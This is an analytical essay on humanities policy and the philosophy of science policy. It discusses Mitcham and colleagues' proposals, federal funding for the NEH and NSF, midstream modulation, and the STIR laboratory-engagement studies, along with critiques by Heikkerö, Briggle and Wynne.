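In *Humanities for Policy—and a Policy for the Humanities*, Frodeman, Mitcham and Pielke (2003) proposed a "humanities policy" with two parts, like those of science policy. Humanities scholars would help policymakers with their problems, and governments would decide how to support the humanities so that scholars could give that help.

Climate change is their main example of the first half. People experience weather, but nobody can feel a change in its average over decades and across continents, so without scientists there would be no climate policy. The United States had by then spent $25 billion on climate research, most of it on better predictions. The three authors argue that the search for more precise facts can become an excuse for not using the facts people already have. No forecast can settle what kind of future people want,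 so the authors would start with a public debate about that and then use science to check whether the country was moving toward it.

Governments tried something similar in the 2015 Paris Agreement, when they set a goal of keeping warming well below 2°C and agreed to report their progress. Ten years later, global emissions were higher than when they signed. So agreeing on a goal isn't enough either, though the authors could fairly reply that diplomats chose this one and most citizens never debated it.

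The essay also gives an example of the humanities already contributing to science policy. In 2001 President George W. Bush set up a Council on Bioethics, and its chairman, Leon Kass, opened its work with Nathaniel Hawthorne's story "The Birthmark", in which a scientist kills his wife by trying to remove a blemish from her cheek. The story is a good introduction to human enhancement. Politics still affected the council, however. In 2004 the White House dropped the biologist Elizabeth Blackburn from the council, whose reports she had disagreed with.

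The three authors use the history of science to argue that the humanities could become useful to government. Before the Second World War, they say, physicists were as unemployable as philosophers. Scientists then stopped talking about "pure" research and sought funding for "basic" research, a word that suggested curiosity to scientists and future applications to politicians. But physicists had also just produced radar and the atomic bomb, and humanities scholars have nothing so dramatic to show. The authors call the idea that the humanities improve policy a hypothesis, and admit that few people have seriously examined it. They also blame humanities scholars for some of the field's troubles, and describe part of the scholars' recent work as "at once irritating and irrelevant".

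They make three recommendations:

- Collaborations in applied ethics should expand to include history, literature and the rest of philosophy.
- Scientists, engineers and humanities scholars should form alliances to win funding for shared topics, as in the New Directions project.
- Researchers should compile statistics on the humanities to match those on science and engineering.

The American Academy of Arts and Sciences was already working on the third and has published such statistics since 2009. They include useful data on topics such as degrees, jobs and funding, but they can't show whether historians have improved any policy.

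### The money

According to the essay, the humanities received less than 1% of the $100 billion of public money that the United States invested in knowledge in 2003. The NSF's budget was five times that of the National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH) in 1979 and 33 times as large in 1997. The change is large, although these ratios don't show what the right balance is, since scientific research often needs expensive equipment such as telescopes.

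The funding gap between the NSF and the NEH has continued. According to figures from George Mason University, the NSF's budget for fiscal 2026 is $8.75 billion and the NEH's is $207 million, a ratio of about 42 to 1. The National Humanities Alliance's *Federal Funding for the Humanities* (2026) reports that the NEH's budget rose in cash terms from about $150 million in 2017 to $207 million in 2023 and then stayed there.

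The future of the National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH) is uncertain. Its *Fiscal Year 2027 Congressional Justification* (2026) proposes to close the agency and asks for $38 million to do so. Congress rejected the same proposal for 2026. The House committee's bill for 2027 would give the NEH $135 million, according to *House Appropriations Committee Advances Interior Funding Bill Including Preservation Priorities*. The Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) released its own version on 12 November. The Stand Up for Science Foundation's *Guardrails and Oversight in the Senate FY27 Appropriations Bills* explains that negotiations were still going on later that month, with temporary funding due to run out on 11 December.

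The total also doesn't show who gets the money. In April 2025 the NEH cancelled all its operating grants to the state humanities councils, and a year later the Federation of State Humanities Councils (2026) reported that the councils had received no federal money since the previous summer. In July 2026 the agency announced $41 million in new grants. *NEH announces $41M in new grants* (Veltman 2026) reports that they reflect the Trump administration's interest in subjects such as the country's founding. Any policy for the humanities faces this risk, because if scholars ask for public money on the grounds that they are useful to policymakers, policymakers will have views about what is useful. Frodeman, Mitcham and Pielke don't discuss it.

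### A philosophy of science policy

In 2004 Mitcham and Frodeman proposed a new field to do this work. Their essay opened *Toward a Philosophy of Science Policy*, the collection that Heikkerö reviewed. They name six neighbouring fields and argue that something is missing from them. Heikkerö explains what is missing in four:

- Philosophers of science tend to overlook the society and politics around science.
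- Scholars in science and technology studies look closely at both, but hesitate to say what anyone ought to do.
- Specialists in applied ethics do say what people ought to do, but mostly about particular cases and seldom about larger policies.
- Researchers in policy studies draw on the natural and social sciences and leave out philosophy.

The other two are political philosophy and the philosophy of technology. Rawls, for instance, says very little about which research a just state would fund, and Durbin complained that Mitcham had neglected politics.

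The gaps were only partial. Philip Kitcher, a philosopher of science who also wrote for the collection, had asked in a 2001 book how a democracy should choose its research. Philosophers of science had also not always been so detached. Plaisance and Elliott (2021), in *A Framework for Analyzing Broadly Engaged Philosophy of Science*, recount that the Philosophy of Science Association's early bylaws included language about encouraging practical benefits, which the association removed in the late 1950s. They cite historians who partly blame the wider retreat on the NSF's preference for funding philosophy that kept values out, which would mean that science policy contributed to philosophers' neglect of the subject.

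Mitcham and Frodeman pair branches of philosophy, such as logic, ethics, epistemology (the study of knowledge) and ontology (the study of what exists), with the five tasks that the political scientist Harold Lasswell gave to the policy sciences in 1971. Lasswell's tasks are to clarify goals, describe trends, analyse conditions, project future developments, and invent, evaluate and select alternatives. Pairing each of the four branches with each task makes a grid of twenty cells, each of which suggests questions.

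In the cell where epistemology meets the projection of future developments, a philosopher can examine how an agency uses forecasts. Suppose an agency must decide whether to dredge the chromium out of the polluted river, and wants to spend three years on a computer model of how the mud will move. A philosopher could first ask which forecasts would change the agency's decision. If it would dredge whatever the model predicted, it doesn't need the model. The philosopher could then ask what the model's past success shows, since a model that has predicted ten ordinary floods may be unreliable for a flood larger than any on record. Finally, the philosopher could ask how sure the agency needs to be, which depends on whether it would be worse to dredge a safe river or leave a dangerous one. The agency might decide to skip the model, test the water and fish every spring, and dredge if the chromium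 passes an agreed level.

Heikkerö doubts that traditional philosophical categories fit policy questions as neatly as the grid suggests, and the example supports him. The last question began as one about knowledge and ended as one about which harm matters more, so it belongs to ethics as well. He mentions more radical starting points in the work of the pragmatist Larry Hickman, who rethinks the distinction between facts and values, and Bruno Latour, who rethinks the one between nature and society. However, he suspects that Latour's position is too strong to found a new field on. The grid may still be useful as a checklist if its users accept that an answer can belong to more than one category.

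He also criticises the collection for centring on the United States, even though its authors come from seven countries. In Finland, he says, people see science as much less political, and in 2005 Europeans had no real debates about intelligent design or whether the climate was changing. This doesn't undermine the general argument, but it suggests that the questions worth asking will differ from place to place.

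He also wonders how far the collection's articles belong to the editors' programme. One of the most useful doesn't need the grid. In *Science Policy in Its Social Context*, Sarewitz, Foladori and colleagues (2004) argue that policymakers credit research with benefits that depend largely on other things. They cite an anthropologist's study of Sardinia after the Second World War, which tested whether malaria was holding back the economy. Malaria reduced the peasants' production by less than 10%, while landowners took about 30% in rent. A medical research programme could have ended the disease without removing the larger cause of poverty.

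### The policy turn

Adam Briggle, a philosopher at the University of North Texas, sets a harder test for work of this kind. Philosophers of technology often speak of an "empirical turn", in which they stopped making grand claims about technology in general and began to study particular devices. In *The Policy Turn in the Philosophy of Technology*, Briggle (2016) replies that they changed what they said but still wrote for one another. Briggle thinks that in a real policy turn, philosophers begin with problems as people debate them in public, and prove the worth of their work to those people while the debate is going on.

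Briggle and Frodeman call this field philosophy. As Plaisance and Elliott summarise it, field philosophers start from a problem as the people involved define and dispute it, write for those people, and succeed if they help achieve goals outside the discipline. Briggle tried this himself when he helped lead a campaign against fracking in Denton, Texas. Voters there banned fracking in November 2014, but the state legislature overrode the ban six months later. It is hard to say whether that counts as success. The gas companies had goals too, so the test depends on whose goals the philosopher adopts.

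Mitcham's essays meet Briggle's test unevenly. The essays of 2000 and 2003 reached beyond philosophers because they appeared in a magazine for people who work on science policy. But the first starts from a phrase that policy scholars liked to use, and the second from the low standing of the humanities, which worries professors more than it worries the public. The 2002 article starts from a live dispute over the American budget, but it was published in Spanish in an academic journal that few members of Congress probably read. The 2004 essay is furthest from what Briggle wants, because it starts from gaps between academic fields. Even in October 2024, when Mitcham called on political philosophers to pay more attention to engineering, he started from something a discipline had neglected.

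The essays are still worth taking seriously. Plaisance and Elliott warn that strict definitions lead people to argue about what counts as engaged philosophy, when several kinds of work can help. For example, a philosopher may benefit the public by working only with scientists, and somebody has to persuade other philosophers that policy is worth their time. But the essays argue for joining public debates rather than joining them, so the New Directions teams, with their water projects, came closer to Briggle's idea than any of the essays did.

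## Governing technology from inside the laboratory

In his essays, Mitcham asks philosophers to join decisions about research, and he helped propose a way to do this in the laboratory. *Midstream Modulation of Technology* (Fisher, Mahajan and Mitcham, 2006) argues that scientists and engineers can bring social concerns into the small, everyday choices they make during research. Mitcham wrote it with Erik Fisher, who studies science policy, and Roop Mahajan, a mechanical engineer. They drew partly on a study Fisher was conducting in an engineering laboratory at the University of Colorado. Fisher's poster about the study, *Integrating Societal Concerns into Nanotechnology Research*, lists Mahajan and Mitcham as his advisers.

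### Promotion, control and the earlier remedies

Governments usually give some agencies the job of promoting technology and others the job of controlling it. In the United States, for example, the National Institutes of Health pays for medical research, and the Food and Drug Administration decides whether companies may sell the resulting drugs. Fisher and colleagues think this division discourages researchers from considering the wider effects of their work, because control seems to be someone else's job.

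Until the mid-1970s the Atomic Energy Commission both promoted nuclear power and regulated its safety. Congress divided those jobs between two agencies after critics complained that the commission was too easy on the industry. Fisher and colleagues want researchers to do a little of both jobs themselves, which they think earlier ways of controlling technology left out. They don't propose merging the agencies again.

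The oldest way to govern technology is to regulate it after it causes harm. Governments passed laws on factory machinery, buildings, food and drugs in response to injuries and poisonings, and scientists and engineers only had to comply. There were exceptions, such as when biologists in the mid-1970s suspended some of their own experiments on combining DNA from different organisms. But researchers can't routinely stop work as a means of control.

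In technology assessment, experts try to predict the social, ethical and environmental effects of a technology, so that legislators can decide whether to fund or regulate it. Congress had an Office of Technology Assessment from 1972 to 1995. Assessment starts the discussion earlier, but the predictions are unreliable. Someone assessing the mobile phone in 1980 would have had to foresee online banking and the phone's effect on teenagers' sleep. Fisher and colleagues also object that the early assessors treated technology as an outside force acting on society, although users and companies keep changing it. They prefer a later Dutch version, constructive technology assessment, which involves more people and tries to influence designers as well as legislators.

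The Human Genome Project, which mapped human DNA, spent 3 to 5% of its American funding on ELSI, a programme about the project's ethical, legal and social implications. In their 2003 essay, Frodeman, Mitcham and Pielke cited ELSI as a hopeful precedent for humanities policy. The 2006 paper is less hopeful. ELSI did sometimes influence policy, but many critics thought it lacked the means to do its job. Smolka and Fisher (2024) explain in *Technology assessment in science and engineering* that ELSI came to be seen as powerless over the science because it ran in parallel with the research. This is a bit hard on ELSI, whose researchers warned about genetic discrimination for years before Congress passed a law against it in 2008. But that law limits how insurers and employers use genetic information, and has little to do with how laboratories produce it.

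Upstream engagement brings the public into the discussion before a technology has gathered momentum. In Denmark's consensus conferences, which began in the 1980s, a panel of ordinary citizens questions experts and reports its conclusions. British reformers wanted similar discussions about nanotechnology, which uses materials measured in billionths of a metre. Fisher and colleagues support such discussions, but point out that researchers must then apply what they have learned in the laboratory, where the public is absent. If a panel says that nanotechnology must not harm rivers, an engineer choosing a solvent may not know how to act on that, particularly since engineering courses teach students to set broad questions aside to keep problems manageable.

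### The midstream

Anyone who tries to steer a technology faces a dilemma that David Collingridge described in 1980. Early on, people can still change its direction but don't know what its effects will be. Later they can see the effects, but by then companies have built factories and customers have formed habits. Fisher and colleagues think the best opportunity may lie in between. They divide the life of a technology into three stages:

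- Upstream, governments and other funders authorise research. They mainly decide what to study.
- Midstream, scientists and engineers implement it. They mainly decide how.
- Downstream, users adopt the results, adapt them or reject them. They mainly decide whether to use them.

For instance, a government might authorise research on a cheaper way to tan leather. The chemists then decide whether to test chromium salts or plant extracts, and whether to measure only the softness of the leather or also the metal in the waste water. Years later, tanneries decide whether to buy the process. If nobody measured the waste water, people living downstream will discover the chromium only after tanneries start using the process.

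Fisher and colleagues recognise that this looks rather like the linear model Mitcham had criticised. They reply that influence also runs backwards, as when a laboratory result changes what a government wants to fund, and that each stage contains smaller decisions about what to do, how to do it and whether to do it at all. The chemists' choice of what to measure was one such decision, since it wasn't in the government's instructions.

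The word "modulation" comes from Arie Rip, a Dutch scholar of technology. Rip thinks innovation has so much momentum that people who try to force it in a new direction usually fail, and that they do better to adjust what is already happening. Midstream modulation means adjusting research in light of social concerns, within the limits of a laboratory's equipment, money and skills.

Midstream modulation has three steps. Researchers already modulate their work without thinking about it, whenever a colleague's comment or a late delivery changes an experiment. Fisher and colleagues call this de facto modulation. It becomes reflexive when researchers notice the influences on their choices and see their own part in a larger process. It becomes goal-directed when they use that awareness to pursue an aim, such as reducing toxic waste.

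The paper mentions several tools for the last step, such as adding environmental requirements to a design, or imagining a desirable technology and working back to what engineers would need to do now. But Fisher and colleagues care less about which tools researchers use than about whether the tools make sense to the researchers, and they expect methods imposed from outside to seem tedious or even harmful. They also acknowledge that greater awareness may not change what anyone does, and say that changing behavior isn't the immediate aim. This makes the proposal hard to test, because a laboratory where nothing changes could still count as a success.

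### One decision about nanotubes

In 2003 Congress passed a law requiring that nanotechnology research include, as far as possible, research on social, ethical and environmental concerns, but the law didn't specify how to do this. Fisher and Mahajan (2006) argue in *Contradictory intent?* that the law's aims also conflicted, since Congress wanted rapid development too.

Fisher tried out a method in the Thermal and Nanotechnology Laboratory at Colorado. For twelve weeks an "embedded humanist" worked with three graduate researchers, according to *nanotechnology and society*, a web page that summarises the study. The humanist asked the researchers to explain their decisions as they made them. The aim was to show them that they could choose differently, without trying to change what they chose.

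The discussions covered the opportunity or problem, the considerations that bear on it, the alternatives, and the outcome. *Laboratory Engagements* (Fisher, 2008) describes a researcher who wondered whether carbon nanotubes, extremely thin cylinders of carbon, would grow inside a fibre. That was the opportunity, and the considerations included the fibre's size and properties and the experimental procedure. The researcher didn't know if the result would have any use, but thought it was worth trying.

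The alternatives concerned the catalyst, which starts the nanotubes growing. At first the researcher could think only of ferrocene, an iron compound, but then suggested that ferrofluid, a liquid containing tiny magnetic particles, might work. The experiment with ferrocene failed, but the one with ferrofluid succeeded, so the researcher could do without ferrocene, which was "messy". A doctoral dissertation from August 2007 reports nanotube growth inside quartz tubes and fibres as narrow as 50 micrometres, about the width of a hair.

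Besides trying the new catalyst, this researcher changed a disposal method and the experimental set-up during the study, and drew up safety rules. The other two made no such changes, although Fisher measured an increase in awareness in all three. Two of the three resisted at first but later supported the exercise. Early objections included "it's not our job". Fisher and Mahajan found that the conversations didn't hamper the research and added value to it.

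The study shows that such conversations are possible and can be useful, but it involved only three people and had no comparison group. Someone whose experiment with ferrocene has failed will probably look for another catalyst anyway. The example is also easy because the cleaner option worked better. It would be more impressive if a researcher had accepted a slower or less publishable experiment for the sake of people outside the laboratory.

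### From one laboratory to thirty

Fisher then set up a larger programme, Socio-Technical Integration Research (STIR), with money from the NSF. His co-director was David Guston, who had proposed "collaborative assurance" in place of the social contract for science. Their annual report, *STIR* (Fisher and Guston 2012), describes a plan for 20 laboratory studies by ten doctoral students from the humanities and social sciences. Each student joined two laboratories in similar fields but different places and used Fisher's questions. Mitcham took part in the project's workshops and meetings. Smolka and Fisher report that the programme eventually included 30 coordinated studies, and that the NSF recommended STIR to Congress as a model in its 2011 budget request.

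The students were often told at first that there was nothing for them to study. The director of a genetics laboratory told Shannon Conley, a political scientist, "We don't really make decisions around here." After going through the questions with her, one of the researchers said, "I guess this really is a decision!" Conley learned to do some of the laboratory's experiments herself, which helped people trust her. The laboratory started a newsletter for patients during her study.

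Other changes were more technical. A researcher in Britain was testing whether nanoparticles in dishwasher detergent stick to plates. After discussing the options with Paul Ellwood, a management student, the researcher switched from testing the wet part of the cycle, where nothing had stuck, to the dry part, where the results were much more revealing. Those results matter to people who eat off the plates. In another laboratory, several people started wearing their lab coats again after Daan Schuurbiers gave a presentation that raised questions about safety. This change is welcome, but a safety officer could also have brought it about.

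In the most interesting case, an environmental engineer told Bastien Miorin, a political science student, that discussing how the laboratory disposed of nanomaterials was "a waste of time". Soon afterwards the engineer stopped putting the materials in the municipal rubbish and called a meeting about whether they were hazardous waste. The group could not settle the question, but the engineer came to think such discussions can still be valuable because they reveal gaps in policy that only people working in the laboratory are likely to notice.

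It is less clear how long the effects last. A year and a half after one of Schuurbiers's studies, the laboratory's director said that some changes had "stuck" and others hadn't, and suggested that the lasting ones fitted a student's own reasons for doing the research. If that is right, the method works best where social concerns and scientific ambition already align. Fisher and Guston were also reporting on their own programme to the agency that paid for it, so they had good reason to choose encouraging stories.

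STIR has an advantage over the old social contract because embedded researchers can also work in companies, while the contract covered only government-funded research. In *Responsible innovation during front-end development*, Flipse and van de Loo (2018) used midstream modulation to help industrial project leaders think about the social side of their work at an early stage.

### Co-responsibility

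Laboratory studies put a lot of responsibility on individual researchers, and Mitcham had already argued in 2003 that they shouldn't carry it alone. He begins with the idea that some duties come with a role, such as being a parent or a doctor. Modern philosophers mostly replaced such duties with abstract principles that apply to everyone. But scientists rediscovered the older idea when they began to worry about fraud and asked what a scientist owes to science.

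Mitcham thinks scientists have come to understand their responsibility more broadly. They first saw it as a collective responsibility among themselves, and later as one held by a community that extends beyond science. He proposes the term "co-responsibility" for the relationship between science and society, in which the public shares responsibility for the integrity of research. He had developed the idea with René von Schomberg, a philosopher who later worked at the European Commission.

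The 2006 paper gives examples of problems that scientists saw but could not solve by themselves. Rachel Carson, a biologist, warned about pesticides in 1962, but it took a government agency to act on much of what she said. The AAAS committee on which Mitcham served argued for protecting scientists who report wrongdoing, but those scientists depended on federal and state laws for that protection. The idea of shared responsibility needs an account of who does what, because each side may leave the work to the other.

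*Global Governance of Science* (Ozoliņa, Mitcham and colleagues 2009), a Commission report, gave part of such an account. In it, eight experts from several continents advised the Commission on how to govern research across borders. Žaneta Ozoliņa chaired the group, Mitcham and Jack Stilgoe were its rapporteurs, and von Schomberg was the Commission's contact. The group respects scientists' self-governance, which has been very good at producing knowledge, but concludes that "self-governance is not enough". It holds that science is ultimately responsible to the good of the larger society, much as Frodeman and Mitcham had argued in 2000.

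The group recommends that funders use grant conditions to promote ethical practice, that all scientists publish their results openly, and that European projects learn from the cultures of their partners elsewhere. It also wants scientists to become more self-critical, for instance through "required collaboration" with other disciplines and with non-scientists. This goes further than midstream modulation, which depends on researchers' consent. A voluntary scheme will miss the laboratories that most need it, but a compulsory one may produce reluctant paragraphs like those many scientists wrote about broader impacts for the NSF.

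### Who asks what the research is for?

Brian Wynne, a sociologist at Lancaster University, introduced the distinction between upstream and downstream engagement. In *Lab Work Goes Social, and Vice Versa* (Wynne 2011), a sympathetic commentary on Schuurbiers's studies, he worries that reflection inside a laboratory may leave the most important questions unexamined. For Wynne, "upstream" refers to questions about the purposes of research as well as to an early stage of research. People can ask or neglect these questions at any time.

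Mitcham uses Schuurbiers's distinction between two kinds of reflection. In first-order reflection, researchers choose between options, such as ferrocene and ferrofluid. In second-order reflection, they question the assumptions behind the options, including what counts as good science and whose interests the work serves. Researchers who stop at the first kind may only get better at serving an industrial sponsor. For example, the chemists who study tanning could find a cleaner salt without asking why the public is paying to make leather cheaper.

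Wynne adds that people outside the laboratory shape research before it begins. His example is genetically modified crops in Britain. After years of protest, in which activists destroyed field trials, the main public funder of plant science reviewed its spending in 2004. The review called for more attention to public concerns and higher priority for research on other kinds of crops, and a new funding programme began to follow these recommendations in 2007. Uninvited protesters had thus influenced, through committees, what laboratories did. Wynne would therefore extend the method to funders, companies and other users of research, and record who refuses to take part.

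Fisher, Mahajan and Mitcham anticipated this objection in 2006, when they wrote that midstream modulation would work best alongside upstream engagement, technology assessment and research like ELSI's. Some laboratory studies have also reached the larger questions. The philosopher Federica Lucivero told one group that it was justifying its work with two contradictory visions, and the director suggested that it might be time to reconsider the research agenda. Schuurbiers also found some second-order reflection, and Wynne accepts that researchers probably need to start with first-order reflection, which is easier.

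But I think Wynne is right about the limits. A director can reconsider an agenda, but a doctoral student on a three-year grant can't do much about the funder's goals. Fear can even keep researchers from speaking up. At Los Alamos National Laboratory, Fisher found scientists who worried that voicing concerns might lead managers or funders to make unhelpful decisions about their research. Smolka and Fisher also acknowledge that unequal power gets in the way of these collaborations, and that researchers and companies sometimes listen to outsiders only when the outsiders' views fit existing plans.

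More recent work has moved in the direction Wynne wanted. Since 2022 the German government has funded NeuroSys, a project to develop AI hardware that is modelled on the brain and should use less energy. Smolka and other social scientists on the project combine STIR with methods for examining people's visions of the future. They interviewed 30 people with a stake in the project, held workshops on possible futures and strategies, and in 2025 met twice with participants to turn the strategies into activities. That year they also began showing pictures of the scenarios to groups including students, young parents, churchgoers and retirees, and passing the groups' opinions back to the project.

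This reaches well beyond the laboratory, but people inside NeuroSys created the scenarios, and the project exists to help bring the hardware to market. The groups may well improve the plans, but they have much less say over whether the public should pay for the hardware at all.
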